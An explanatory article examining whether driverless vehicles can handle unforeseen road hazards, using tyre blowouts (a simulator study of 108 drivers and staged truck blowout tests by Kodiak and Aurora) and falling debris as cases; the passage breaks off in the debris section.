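# Can machines reason about road hazards they have never met? Falling debris, tyre blowouts and other rare events

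## The claim that computers cannot reason about the unforeseen on the road

A driverless car operates with no person responsible for watching the road, unlike driver-assistance products such as Tesla's Autopilot, which require constant human supervision. Driverless taxis now serve the public in several American cities. Waymo, the largest operator, had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

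Since the early public trials of self-driving vehicles, critics have objected that computers cannot reason about hazards they have never met. On this view, human drivers cope with such hazards because they can think about them in general terms, while a computer learns from examples and has no basis for a decision when no example fits. City News Everywhere's *Is it possible for Tesla drivers to fall asleep at the wheel* (2022) mentions two common illustrations, burst tyres and objects falling onto the road. The objection combines claims about roads, human drivers and software, and each needs its own evidence.

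### How a driverless car works

Many driverless cars process a scene in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a category such as "cyclist". Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software compares possible paths for the car and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

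Much of this software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers train a network on recorded examples, changing the values until its output is right often enough. They can also write rules by hand that act on the network's output, such as a rule that requires the car to stop when the network labels something as an animal in the lane.

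An end-to-end driving model uses a single trained network, instead of separate stages, to turn sensor input into a planned path. The design matters for unfamiliar scenes because a staged system passes on only the information that fits its categories. Researchers who had worked on self-driving cars at Nissan complained in The Conversation in early 2024 that such a system treats every human-shaped blob as a pedestrian, whether the person is marching in a demonstration or running after a bus. An end-to-end model need not depend on a fixed list of categories, but engineers have more trouble finding and correcting the cause of a mistake.

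When the software cannot work out how to handle a scene, the car can use a fallback, a prepared routine for reaching a safe state, such as pulling over. It can also use remote assistance, which is advice from a human elsewhere. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review of his own forecasts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the example of Waymo staff telling a car to ignore a missing green signal because the power is out.

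Engineers call a single unusual situation an edge case. Edge cases come from the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together not rare. A scene is out-of-distribution if it differs from the system's training data in ways that matter for the output. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, illustrates this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) with a car trained only on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain falls between the two groups, and the software may treat it arbitrarily as either. A frozen road lies outside both, so the software has no basis for a response. Koopman adds that a situation people find ordinary is still an edge case if the training data underrepresent it.

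Abstraction, the ability in dispute, means treating a new thing as an example of a general kind or relation and applying what is known about that kind or relation to it. A driver who has never seen a mattress slide off a roof rack can still treat it as a large loose object and keep clear.

### Who has made the claim, and in what words

The popular wording of the claim dates from November 2017. On 8 November, a truck reversing into an alley in downtown Las Vegas hit a driverless shuttle that had stopped in its path. Soon afterwards, the journalist Jane McCallion discussed the crash in ITPro's *Why driverless cars don't belong on public roads (yet)*. McCallion suspected that a human driver would have sounded the horn or backed away, and wrote that driverless cars "don't have the ability to think in the abstract ways that humans do".

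The engineer Missy Cummings (2021) used the same crash in a more developed argument in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory information, while top-down reasoning uses expectation to fill in what is missing, as when a driver sees fragments of a lane marking under snow and infers the rest. Cummings ranked driving tasks by increasing uncertainty, from staying in lane to stopping at a stop sign, recognising a stop sign behind leaves, and making sense of several conflicting signs. Machine learning does well at the least uncertain tasks, but Cummings considered tasks that require abstract principles, such as negotiating with another driver, to be beyond it "at least for the foreseeable future". Cummings (2024) presented the same scale in a talk.

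The crash is weaker evidence than either writer made it out to be. Cummings acknowledges that the shuttle could not reverse. Federal investigators found that the attendant on board could not quickly reach the device that sounded the horn and controlled the shuttle manually, as KNPR's *Feds* (2019) reported. Their brief, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, gave the probable cause as the truck driver's decision to back into the alley while expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. That expectation was itself an abstraction, which the driver had formed from years of experience with how other drivers give way and applied to a vehicle without a driver.

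Other critics describe the missing ability differently. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023), Gary Marcus repeats an argument from a 2016 interview. A person who meets a parade can reason that there are a lot of people and that it would be best to wait, whereas "the systems are just memorizing things". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the cars lack common sense. Mitchell's 2019 essay for Aeon, republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), gives the example of a driver who rounds a bend and comes across something in the road. The driver will run over a paper bag, swerve around broken glass and carry on towards a flock of pigeons, knowing that the birds will fly off. More training data, or more rules for unusual situations, would probably not give a car this knowledge. The researchers in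 The Conversation call the missing ability judgement, and deny that people simply recall the most similar situation and take the action that goes with it.

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (June 2017), Brooks described reaching the end of a one-way street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and finding that roadworks had closed the only legal exit, so every way out broke the law. Brooks suspected that cars would have to be "as intelligent as a human" to handle all such cases properly.

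These critics make different predictions. Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive within the lifetimes of many readers, but much later than the industry was promising. Koopman wrote in 2026 that adequate coverage of edge cases was easily a decade away, if it was achievable at all. Brendan Dixon made the strongest version of the claim in June 2019, writing in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* that "AI does not reason. Minds reason." No performance on the road could count against that statement, because it concerns what a machine is rather than what it does. The New Lines Institute (2026) also doubts that machine learning alone can meet safety standards, but it takes no side on whether such systems reason because it thinks the word serves to "distract rather than clarify". Its caution is useful because the rest of the claim can be put in terms that evidence can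 settle.

### The four premises

Taken together, the critics' arguments amount to this:

1. Some road hazards are unprecedented.
2. People handle them by abstraction.
3. Learning systems only match new scenes to old examples.
4. So no amount of data will do.

**Unprecedented hazards.** The usual examples do not support the first premise well. A South Australian government driver's handbook has a section on tyre blowouts. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Krzysztof Czarnecki, 2026) includes blowouts, unsecured cargo and foreign objects in a catalogue of 347 hazardous conditions that draws on 893 videos and 344 images. Even exploding manholes have a long record, with nearly 4,000 dispatches by New York City's fire department between 2009 and 2018.

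The way Czarnecki built the catalogue supports the critics more than its contents do. Czarnecki first combined words such as "exploding" and "unsecured" with the things found on and around roads, using language models to help generate candidates. This systematic step produced about 100 conditions. Czarnecki found the rest, more than two thirds of the total, only by searching for recordings and analysing them, and expects the list to stay incomplete.

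Whether a computer can reason about the unforeseen depends largely on whether the hazard is a new instance of a known kind or a new kind of event. A wardrobe lying in the lane may resemble nothing in the training data, but it is still a solid object in the way, and a car can brake for it without knowing what it is. New kinds of event are harder. In October 2023 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pedestrians and cars are in every training set, but a pedestrian under the car after someone else's collision is a new kind of event. In a milder example from Koopman, a car should stop and then drive on at a stop sign on a fixed pole, even if a pedestrian's hand is resting on it, but must stay where it is when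 a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Tests with unfamiliar debris show how cars handle new instances, while the floods and fireworks crowds that driverless fleets have met are better evidence of how they handle new kinds of event.

Critics mostly support the second premise with imagined drivers. Koopman gives a less flattering account of real drivers, who "muddle through" when they meet something new. Sometimes they extrapolate from a sound understanding of the world, and sometimes they merely notice that something feels wrong and slow down to give themselves time, which a machine might do with very little abstraction. The South Australian government acknowledges in its advice to learners that expecting the unexpected is "easy to say, but harder to do". There is also less research on what people do in an emergency than the claim would suggest. Johnson, Engström and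 colleagues (2025) noted in *Looking for an out* that earlier experiments had concentrated on how quickly drivers respond, and they designed a simulator study of which evasive manoeuvre drivers choose and how they carry it out. Simulated tyre failures and hazard perception tests provide further evidence on this premise.

Several of the critics' favourite examples concern anticipation, which means acting on signs that a hazard may arise. Dixon mentions a ball that bounces into the street, probably followed by a child, and an ice cream truck likely to draw children who are still out of sight. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' driver's manual, in *Seeing Hazards*, similarly distinguishes hazards from emergencies. A car that suddenly brakes hard while heading for a freeway exit is a hazard, because its driver may swing back onto the road. Once it cuts in front, it is an emergency, and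 the driver behind can only react. According to an undated University of Leicester article, people slow down when something might happen, while most autonomous systems "react to recognised patterns".

However, a system can have either anticipation or abstraction without the other. A network could learn from enough recordings that children follow balls without grasping any wider principle, and it could brake for an object of unknown type without having foreseen anything. A system with no manhole fires in its training data would need both abilities to deal with smoke rising from a manhole, which can appear minutes before an explosion.

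The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that computers match what they see to past examples, and much of the evidence for that premise is old. Cummings cited image-recognition software that failed to identify a motorcycle lying on its side, and experiments in which four small stickers caused a stop sign to be read as a speed limit sign. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. These particular systems did fail to generalise, but their failures do not establish a limit on all machine learning.

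A later failure is harder to interpret. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings wrote in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that the software had guessed where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. In a sense the software did what the critics say software cannot do, because it applied general knowledge about buses to an unfamiliar one, but it used the wrong type of bus as its guide.

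The word "only" is also too strong. A car on a public road practically never receives the same image twice, so any trained network that drives at all is responding to new scenes. The important question is how far a scene can differ from the network's training examples before its answers become unreliable. Some of the limits are deliberate. Carscoops' *AI Can't Think On Its Feet As Weird Situations Stump Self-Driving Cars* (2024) describes developers who limited how many causal judgements their systems made because they feared unpredictable false alarms. Newer driving models that write out their reasons before acting are a more current test of the claim, provided that those reasons affect the driving.

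**No amount of data.** Koopman (2018) supplied the arithmetic for the fourth premise. If a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and its developer tests it for a billion miles, it will meet about 1,000 surprises. Koopman showed that the value of this testing depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between appearances of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
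| Miles between surprises of all kinds | 1 million | 1 million |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Result once engineers fix what they saw | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

In the right-hand column, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 repairs make the car only about 1% better. Nobody knows which column is closer to real roads, though Koopman thinks the tail is heavy. The calculation also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If a system can treat many kinds as instances of a more general one, a single repair may remove hundreds, and the results in the right-hand column start to resemble those in the left. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole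 classes of unusual situation will help, and also calls for vehicles that can detect when they are facing a surprise.

Experience since then partly supports the critics. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the bar were 99.9%, but that many traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. That means 3 failures in 100,000 rather than 100. Koopman also points out that retraining can fail even for a known problem, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has an interest in saying so, because it would benefit from its head start in a long and expensive race.

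The main reply to this claim appeared in 2017, in the comments under Brooks's essay. A reader named Brad argued that developers put every strange event into a simulator, generate a thousand variants of it and test each new version of the software against them all. Cases the software still can't handle go to a human in a control centre. Brad said failures would never reach zero but needed only to become rare enough, and that "humans fail at strange road situations all the time". Brooks replied that the teams building the simulators agreed the long tail of rare events would take a long time to fill out. Koopman now accepts that failures need only be rare enough, but disputes whether the industry has reached that point. He thinks the companies' reliance on remote assistance shows that they have given up on catching every edge case. Simulations can test how well the software handles rare events,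 and crash records can indicate how much the remaining surprises affect overall safety.

### Reasoning at road speed

Cummings argued in 2023 that the AI in cars works on the same principles as language models, so neither can understand a situation. This comparison now helps critics less, because AI does reason abstractly in other fields. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was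 highly unlikely to have found it. The general claim that systems trained on examples cannot handle abstractions is no longer tenable.

It does not follow that a car can do the same. A mathematical problem arrives in exact terms, and a model can discard a failed attempt and start again. A driving system begins with sensor readings that may be incomplete or wrong. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres every second, so a useful conclusion may have to arrive within a fraction of a second, and the car must then act on it. Whether a system can reason abstractly under those conditions remains open. Three questions make it possible to judge individual cases:

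1. Did the system respond suitably to a kind of hazard absent from its training? The response may be as modest as slowing down and keeping clear. The absence is often the harder part to establish, since outsiders rarely know everything a company's training data contain.
2. Did it act before the hazard was there to be seen? Quick braking for a visible obstacle is reaction, however new the obstacle may be.
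3. Did its reasoning cause its action? A model can write a sensible account of a scene and steer by something else.

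## A tyre failing at speed: drivers in a simulator and a driverless truck

Burst tyres are often cited as a hazard that people can reason about and computers cannot. They are also one of the few such hazards for which there is evidence about both people and computers. Researchers in the United States have tested ordinary drivers with sudden tyre failures in a simulator, and two developers of self-driving trucks have staged blowouts on test tracks.

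### What a failed tyre does to a vehicle

A blowout is a rapid loss of air from a tyre. In a tread separation, the tread and the outer steel belt come away from the rest of the tyre, which may stay inflated. Some separations are partial, and *A Comparison of 25 High Speed Tire Disablements* describes cases where a loose flap of tread stays on the tyre for some time. Pieces that come off become debris for other drivers.

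A damaged tyre creates drag, which pulls the vehicle towards that side. It also loses much of its cornering force, the sideways grip that lets a vehicle turn and stops its rear from sliding out. In the tyre model used in *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios* (Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues, 2003), a normal tyre under a load of 1,875 pounds could produce about 1,600 pounds of sideways force, but the same tyre without its tread produced about 400.

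When a car is travelling straight ahead, a rear tyre failure is in theory more dangerous than a front one, because the rear tyres stop the tail from swinging round. The danger grows when the driver steers towards the shoulder, which is on the right on an American road. Steering right shifts weight onto the left-hand tyres, so a failed left rear tyre has to carry more load when it has the least grip.

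Most tyres on an 18-wheel truck sit in pairs, so if one fails, its neighbour can take some of the load until the truck stops. Wendel, writing for the self-driving truck company Kodiak, explains in *Tire blowouts* that the two front tyres are single and do all the steering. An older study by UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transport research institute, found tyre failures in a very small share of fatal truck crashes, and failures away from the steering axle in an even smaller share.

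Engineers describe a vehicle's tendency to resist or exaggerate a turn with a number called the understeer gradient. Suppose a car drives round a circle of fixed size while its speed slowly rises. The understeer gradient is the number of extra degrees the front wheels must turn for each additional g of sideways acceleration, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its unit is therefore degrees per g. In moderate cornering the relation is close to a straight line:

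front-wheel angle = angle needed at very low speed + (understeer gradient × sideways acceleration in g)

If the gradient is positive, the car understeers, and the driver must turn the wheel further as speed rises to stay on the circle. If it is zero, the car is neutral. If it is negative, the car oversteers, and the driver must turn the wheel back as speed rises. Otherwise the car turns more tightly than intended, which raises the sideways acceleration and can end in a spin.

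In the vehicles that Ranney and colleagues modelled, losing the tread from a rear tyre lowered the understeer gradient by about 3.5 degrees per g. For a vehicle that started at 4.7 degrees per g, the extra steering needed in a 0.2 g bend fell from 0.94 degrees to about 0.22. A vehicle that started at 2.4 fell below zero and oversteered. The driver feels only the noise and shaking, and may steer too sharply for the shoulder by turning the wheel as far as they would have before the tyre failed.

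### How common tyre failures are

NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency, counts 511 deaths in tyre-related crashes in 2024. That is about 1.3% of the 39,254 road deaths that IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* gives for the year, or one tyre-related death for every 6.4 billion miles driven.

Figures for crashes are older and less certain. SafetyNow's *Tire Wear Stats and Facts* cites a National Transportation Safety Board figure of roughly 33,000 passenger-vehicle crashes and 19,000 injuries a year. The law firm Arnold & Itkin cites an NHTSA estimate of 78,392 crashes a year from before tyre pressure monitors became common. In 2014 NHTSA put the average number of deaths at 195 a year, but the statistician Randy Whitfield objected that the agency had relied on a small sample of crashes, according to ISHN's *Federal regulators deflated the numbers on tire related crash deaths*.

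At 33,000 tyre-related crashes a year, the United States has about 90 a day, or one for every 100 million miles driven. Americans drive roughly 9,700 miles a year per person, so at that rate the average person would have a tyre-related crash about once every 10,000 years. Tyre failures that end harmlessly must be more common, but crash statistics don't include them.

For trucks, the share depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Kodiak cites a federal estimate that tyre problems caused about 15% of truck-related crashes. FreightWaves' *When the rubber meets the road, how will autonomous trucks handle blowouts?* reports that a flat tyre or blowout was listed as the cause of 28 of the 4,965 fatal truck crashes in 2020, or about 0.6%.

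A tyre failure is therefore new to most drivers who experience one, but well known to the people who write driving handbooks and build vehicles. So it is a reasonable test of how a person copes with a surprise, but a poor test of whether a machine can handle something its developers did not foresee.

### What 108 drivers did

NHTSA sponsored the study by Ranney and colleagues after tread separations on Firestone tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer had renewed interest in how drivers react. The drivers sat in a Jeep Cherokee cab inside the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa, a large dome on a moving base that lets the driver feel acceleration, braking and steering.

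The 108 drivers fell into three equal age groups, from 18 to 65, with as many women as men. The researchers told them they were there to judge how realistic the simulator was. After a practice drive, each person drove about 12 miles. Then, on a straight divided highway at about 75 mph (120 km/h) in light traffic, a rear tyre lost its tread. For four seconds the simulator played a recording of a real tread separation and shook the cab. The simulated tyre then behaved like a tyre without tread. If the driver had not responded after 15 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat explained what had happened and asked the person to drive as they normally would with such a failure.

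The experimenter then revealed the purpose of the study and said that a tyre would fail on the next drive. The experimenter also advised half the drivers to keep going straight, brake gradually and then pull off the road. The second failure came about two minutes into the new drive.

Each driver used one of three simulated vehicles for both failures. Vehicle 1 was based on a real sport utility vehicle, and Vehicles 2 and 3 were hypothetical versions of it with less understeer. A driver counted as having lost control if the vehicle rotated faster than 15 degrees per second, a threshold that matched the video evidence in 214 of the 216 trials.

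| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understeer gradient with four good tyres (degrees per g) | 4.72 | 3.42 | 2.40 |
| Gradient after the left rear tyre lost its tread | 1.10 | 0.09 | −1.17 |
| Lost control, unexpected failure | 6 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Lost control, expected failure | 1 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Lost control, all trials | 10% | 35% | 68% |

Across all three vehicles, drivers lost control in 55% of the unexpected failures and 20% of the expected ones. When the failure was unexpected, 69% of drivers aged 55 to 65 lost control, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 25, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The gap disappeared when drivers were warned.

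The drivers' first reactions explain much of this. In the unexpected failures, 71 drivers steered first, 37 did nothing until the experimenter spoke, and nobody braked first. Of those who steered first, 47 lost control. In the expected failures, only four of the 63 drivers who braked first lost control, compared with half of the 28 who steered first. Braking first also nearly removed the difference between the vehicles. Among drivers who steered first in the unexpected failures, the share who lost control ranged from 13% in Vehicle 1 to 97% in Vehicle 3. Among those who braked first in the expected failures, it was between 4% and 11% for every vehicle.

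In all but one of the trials in which the vehicle became unstable, it did so after the driver steered. Drivers who lost control had also been travelling faster, averaging 73 mph when they first steered, compared with 60 mph for those who stopped safely. The researchers counted any wheel movement of at least four degrees that lasted half a second as steering. A threshold this low may have included some ordinary lane-keeping, so a driver recorded as steering was not necessarily responding to the tyre failure.

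The advice made no difference to the outcome. Eleven of the 54 drivers who received it lost control, as did ten of the 54 who did not. The advice may still have been sound, because most of the drivers who followed it would have braked first anyway. Thirty-one of the advised drivers did so, compared with 32 of the others. Advised drivers also waited about two seconds longer before steering, but this was apparently not enough to help.

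These results bear on the premise that people handle unfamiliar hazards by abstraction. A driver who hears banging from the back of the car could reason that something is wrong with the vehicle and that they should slow down gently, but few of the surprised drivers behaved as if they had reasoned this way. They typically steered for 10 to 15 seconds before releasing the accelerator. Once they knew what kind of event was coming, most slowed down first without being advised to. The drivers seem to have been able to work out a sensible response to a failed tyre, but had difficulty recognising that they had one.

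The study's design limits that conclusion because the expected failure always came second. Every driver who was warned had been through a tread separation a few minutes earlier, and many had just spun off the road. The improvement from 55% to 20% therefore mixes the effects of the warning and of practice. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a group of drivers warned before their first failure.

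### Objections to the simulator study

The most detailed criticism came from Rucoba, Carr and colleagues (2011), engineers at a Houston consultancy, who argued in *An Analysis of Driver Reactions to Tire Failures* that the simulated tyre was far too slippery. They compared it with measurements of a real tyre of the same type without its tread and outer belt, and found that the simulated tyre produced only about a third as much sideways force at large slip angles (the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels). The Jeep model had also been checked against the real vehicle only at speeds up to 50 mph.

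Their second complaint was that the simulator gave drivers too few signs that a tyre had failed. In 54 of the 216 trials, the experimenter had to tell the driver about the failure. In the critics' own tests with real vehicles, vibration and noise built up before the tread came off, and the extra drag required a small steering correction. Ranney and colleagues reported that many drivers noticed the noise, looked around and carried on when nothing else happened. Critics who later obtained the steering, braking and acceleration data concluded that most of the drivers had never realised that a tyre had failed. A follow-up paper, *The Effectiveness of the National Advanced Driving Simulator* (Rucoba, Liebbe and colleagues, 2013), suggested that unrealistic forces and noise may have produced unusual reactions.

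Rucoba and colleagues also rescored the results for Vehicle 1, the only one based on a real vehicle. They argued that a driver who had stayed in control for 15 seconds before the experimenter spoke should count as a success. That raises the number of surprised drivers who kept control from 30 of 36 to 34. The rescoring is generous, because the dangerous moment comes when the driver tries to leave the road, and the four reclassified drivers lost control when they tried to respond. By the same method, 15 of 36 surprised drivers would still have lost control in Vehicle 2 and 30 of 36 in Vehicle 3, though the critics would reply that no such vehicles exist.

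*An Epidemiologic Analysis of Causal Factors in Tire Failure-Related Traffic Crashes* describes a long-running dispute about blame. Some researchers think that a tyre failure at speed inherently destabilises a vehicle, while others think that driver error is the likelier cause of the crash. Rucoba and colleagues, who are in the second group, hold that a vehicle with a failed rear tyre can still corner at more than 0.4 g, and that a minority of drivers crash because they try to corner harder than that. Carr had presented on vehicle dynamics at a meeting between NHTSA and Ford in 2001, during the Firestone affair, so the critics were neither new to the subject nor disinterested.

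The criticisms make it unwise to apply the 55% figure to real roads. A tyre with too little grip would exaggerate the number of spins, and weak cues would exaggerate the number of drivers who noticed nothing. Ranney and colleagues described their tyre as a worst case and accepted that stronger noise and shaking might have prompted more drivers to act. But the tyre and the sounds were the same on both runs, so these flaws do not easily explain why nobody braked first on one run and 58% did on the next. The critics also find fault with human judgement, since they blame crashes on drivers who steer too hard.

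### Kodiak's staged blowouts

In November 2022 Kodiak released a video of a self-driving truck with a trailer running over a spike that destroyed its left front tyre. A driver sat in the cab with hands off the wheel. Kodiak had worked up to the test over about a year. According to Wendel, its engineers first measured how well the steering software worked at different tyre pressures and adjusted it accordingly. They then ran the truck with a completely flat tyre flopping off the rim. Finally, they mounted a spike on a metal plate and placed it where they knew the truck would pass.

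Kodiak Robotics (2022) reported that after the puncture the system detected the fault and adjusted to the truck's changed behaviour, which included holding the steering at an entirely different angle. It then began its fallback routine, switched on the hazard lights and stopped in its lane. The truck strayed less than 6 inches from the centre of the lane and came to rest 3.1 inches from it. Trucking Dive reported that Kodiak ran the test eight times. On a public highway the truck would normally have pulled onto the shoulder, but Kodiak had it stop in its lane to demonstrate its precision and to avoid dragging a bare rim across the test track.

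A steering controller can do part of this work without identifying the fault. It repeatedly compares the truck's position with the planned path and steers to close the gap, so it will counter a pull to the left whether the cause is a flat tyre or a crosswind. Detecting the fault matters for deciding to stop, and it lets the software use settings suited to a truck with a flat tyre. Kodiak has not said how much of the result came from ordinary correction and how much from identifying the failure.

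The main weakness of the test is its speed. Kodiak said the truck was travelling at about 35 mph (56 km/h), according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Robotics Demonstrates Tire Blowout on Self-Driving Truck* (2022). The company had tested 65 mph only in simulation, where the truck also stayed in its lane. At 65 mph a truck has almost three and a half times as much kinetic energy as at 35. The simulated result depends on how accurately Kodiak modelled a destroyed tyre, and critics faulted the study of human drivers on the same point.

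### Aurora's tests and the record on the road

Aurora, the other main American developer of driverless trucks, treats a blowout as one of many faults that call for the same kind of response. Its Fault Management System monitors the vehicle and determines how it responds when something breaks. In a 2022 demonstration on a public road, a truck responded to system problems by switching on its hazard lights, slowing down and pulling over. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Aurora had first developed the system in simulation. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers this work under the heading "Fail Safely".

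Aurora has since staged a blowout on a driverless truck at its test track in Pittsburgh, in a demonstration for analysts, investors and journalists. According to Beuse (2024), in *Prioritizing Safety*, the truck detected the failure and stopped on the shoulder. This was a more complete manoeuvre than Kodiak's stop in lane, because many drivers in the simulator failed when leaving their lane. But Beuse doesn't give the truck's speed or say which tyre failed.

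Both companies now run trucks without drivers. Aurora's had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). Kodiak had 35 driverless trucks operating in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, at about the same time. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), Kodiak judged that its safety case for long-haul highway driving was 93% complete at the end of August and planned to start that service by the end of the year.

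Neither company appears to have reported a blowout during driverless service or published a physical test at a stated highway speed. The absence of a reported tyre-related crash means little so far. Passenger vehicles have roughly one such crash per 100 million miles, so none would be expected in 440,000 miles, however well or badly the software handled tyre failures.

### Why the results do not give a winner

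Wendel claims that Kodiak's system handles blowouts "better than the average human driver". The company's tests cannot support that, because no human drove the same truck over the same spike. The simulator study cannot support it either. Its drivers were travelling more than twice as fast, in a different kind of vehicle, and they lost the tread of a rear tyre instead of the air from a front one. Their simulated tyre probably had less grip than a real one would have. They also had to decide how to leave the highway, while Kodiak's truck only had to stop in a straight line.

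Preparation is an even bigger difference. The surprised drivers had no reason to expect a tyre failure, whereas Kodiak had tuned its software for one. It would be fairer to compare the truck with the drivers on their second run, who had also had a rehearsal. In Vehicle 1, those drivers kept control 35 times out of 36. A proper comparison would send both experienced truck drivers and the software over a hidden spike at highway speed. That would be dangerous, which is partly why researchers use simulators.

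### Whether foresight is enough

Critics could fairly credit Kodiak's success to its engineers rather than the truck. The engineers knew that tyres burst, gathered data on flat tyres and adjusted the software before the test. The truck therefore responded suitably to a hazard its developers had prepared it for, and the test does not show how it would handle hazards absent from its training. It acted only after the tyre had failed, so it showed no anticipation. It detected the fault and followed a routine, and there is no sign that it worked out what to do from general principles.

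The engineers would answer that a tyre failure requires nothing more. A truck has a limited number of parts, so its developers can consider what happens when each one breaks. They can also make a tyre fail on purpose as often as they like, and so prepare the truck for a blowout before one happens on the highway. The truck company Embark had put blowouts on its list of required capabilities by 2021, long before it expected to run without drivers.

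Careful preparation may even be safer than reasoning on the spot, because the right response to a blowout is not obvious. NHTSA advises drivers to hold their speed if it is safe, steady the vehicle and slow down gradually, and not to slam on the brakes or lift off the accelerator abruptly. An Embark executive told FreightWaves that skilled truck drivers apply the throttle when a steering tyre blows, and only then bring the truck to a stop. Reasoning from the general rule that danger calls for braking could make matters worse. Human drivers also rely here on what others have learned and written down.

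A fallback also involves some abstraction, although the engineers supply it. An Aurora executive said the Fault Management System deals with anything "from blown tires to damaged sensors". To handle such different faults with one routine, the developers had to treat them all as reasons for a vehicle not to continue its journey. The routine can therefore cover a fault that nobody listed, provided the system detects that something is wrong. A system can also apply such a routine in the wrong case, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

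The engineers have the better argument about tyre failures, because the event is well understood, developers can stage it, and a truck does not need abstract reasoning to survive it. The critics are right that this does not refute their broader claim, since it is much easier to list a vehicle's parts in advance than to list the things that may appear on the road in front of it.

### Hearing a tyre before it fails

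Truck drivers have a different objection, about the minutes before the failure. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions*, published after driverless trucks had begun carrying freight in Texas, argues that an experienced driver hears a tyre losing pressure before the monitoring system registers it. In the earlier FreightWaves article, a manager at the tyre maker Goodyear had similarly said that the driver is usually the one who notices a problem with a tyre. If so, human drivers have an advantage in anticipation, which hazard perception tests measure for events outside the vehicle.

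Some physical evidence supports this. The noise and vibration that Rucoba and colleagues recorded before tread separations would give an attentive driver time to slow down. NHTSA notes that the pressure monitors in ordinary vehicles warn only when a tyre is significantly underinflated. In the kind of tread separation that Ranney and colleagues simulated, the tyre keeps its air, so a pressure sensor might register nothing while a driver felt the whole cab shake.

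But FreightWaves gives no figures for how often or how early drivers detect a failing tyre. The simulator drivers did badly at it, although they were not professional truckers and the cues may have been poor. Roadside inspections also suggest that drivers and fleets miss many faults. During a 2019 inspection campaign, officials took vehicles out of service for tyre and wheel faults more often than for anything except brakes.

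The article attributes the driver's awareness to "years of accumulated pattern recognition" in a particular truck on particular roads. This also weakens the skill as an argument against machines, because critics of driverless cars usually say that pattern recognition is all computers can do. If a driver recognises a failing tyre because it sounds like earlier ones, a network with microphones and vibration sensors could in principle learn to do the same. Tyre makers are already working on parts of this. Goodyear uses predictive algorithms to estimate when a tyre is likely to have a problem, and Kodiak has agreed to share with Bridgestone data on the forces acting on its tyres.

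Until such systems are proven, developers rely on people to inspect the trucks. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, told FreightWaves that in the short term humans would carry out full inspections before and after a trip. Inspection should prevent many blowouts, since most result from underinflation, which makes the tyre flex and overheat, but it will not catch a tyre that picks up a nail 100 miles later. A driver might hear that tyre failing. Neither Kodiak's spike test nor Aurora's test-track blowout was designed to measure whether a driverless truck would notice it as early.

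## Debris on the road: seeing an object of unknown kind and deciding what to do

Almost anything can fall off another vehicle, so debris is a better test than a burst tyre of whether a driving system can cope with things its developers did not prepare for individually.

### How often debris causes crashes

Road debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). In an average year these crashes injured 5,467 people and killed 72, fewer than one in 500 of the country's road deaths.

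The figures are estimates, because national crash databases do not record whether debris was involved. The researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan to find out how often crashes that looked debris-related actually involved debris, then applied those shares to national counts. If police elsewhere code crashes differently, the true numbers could be higher or lower.

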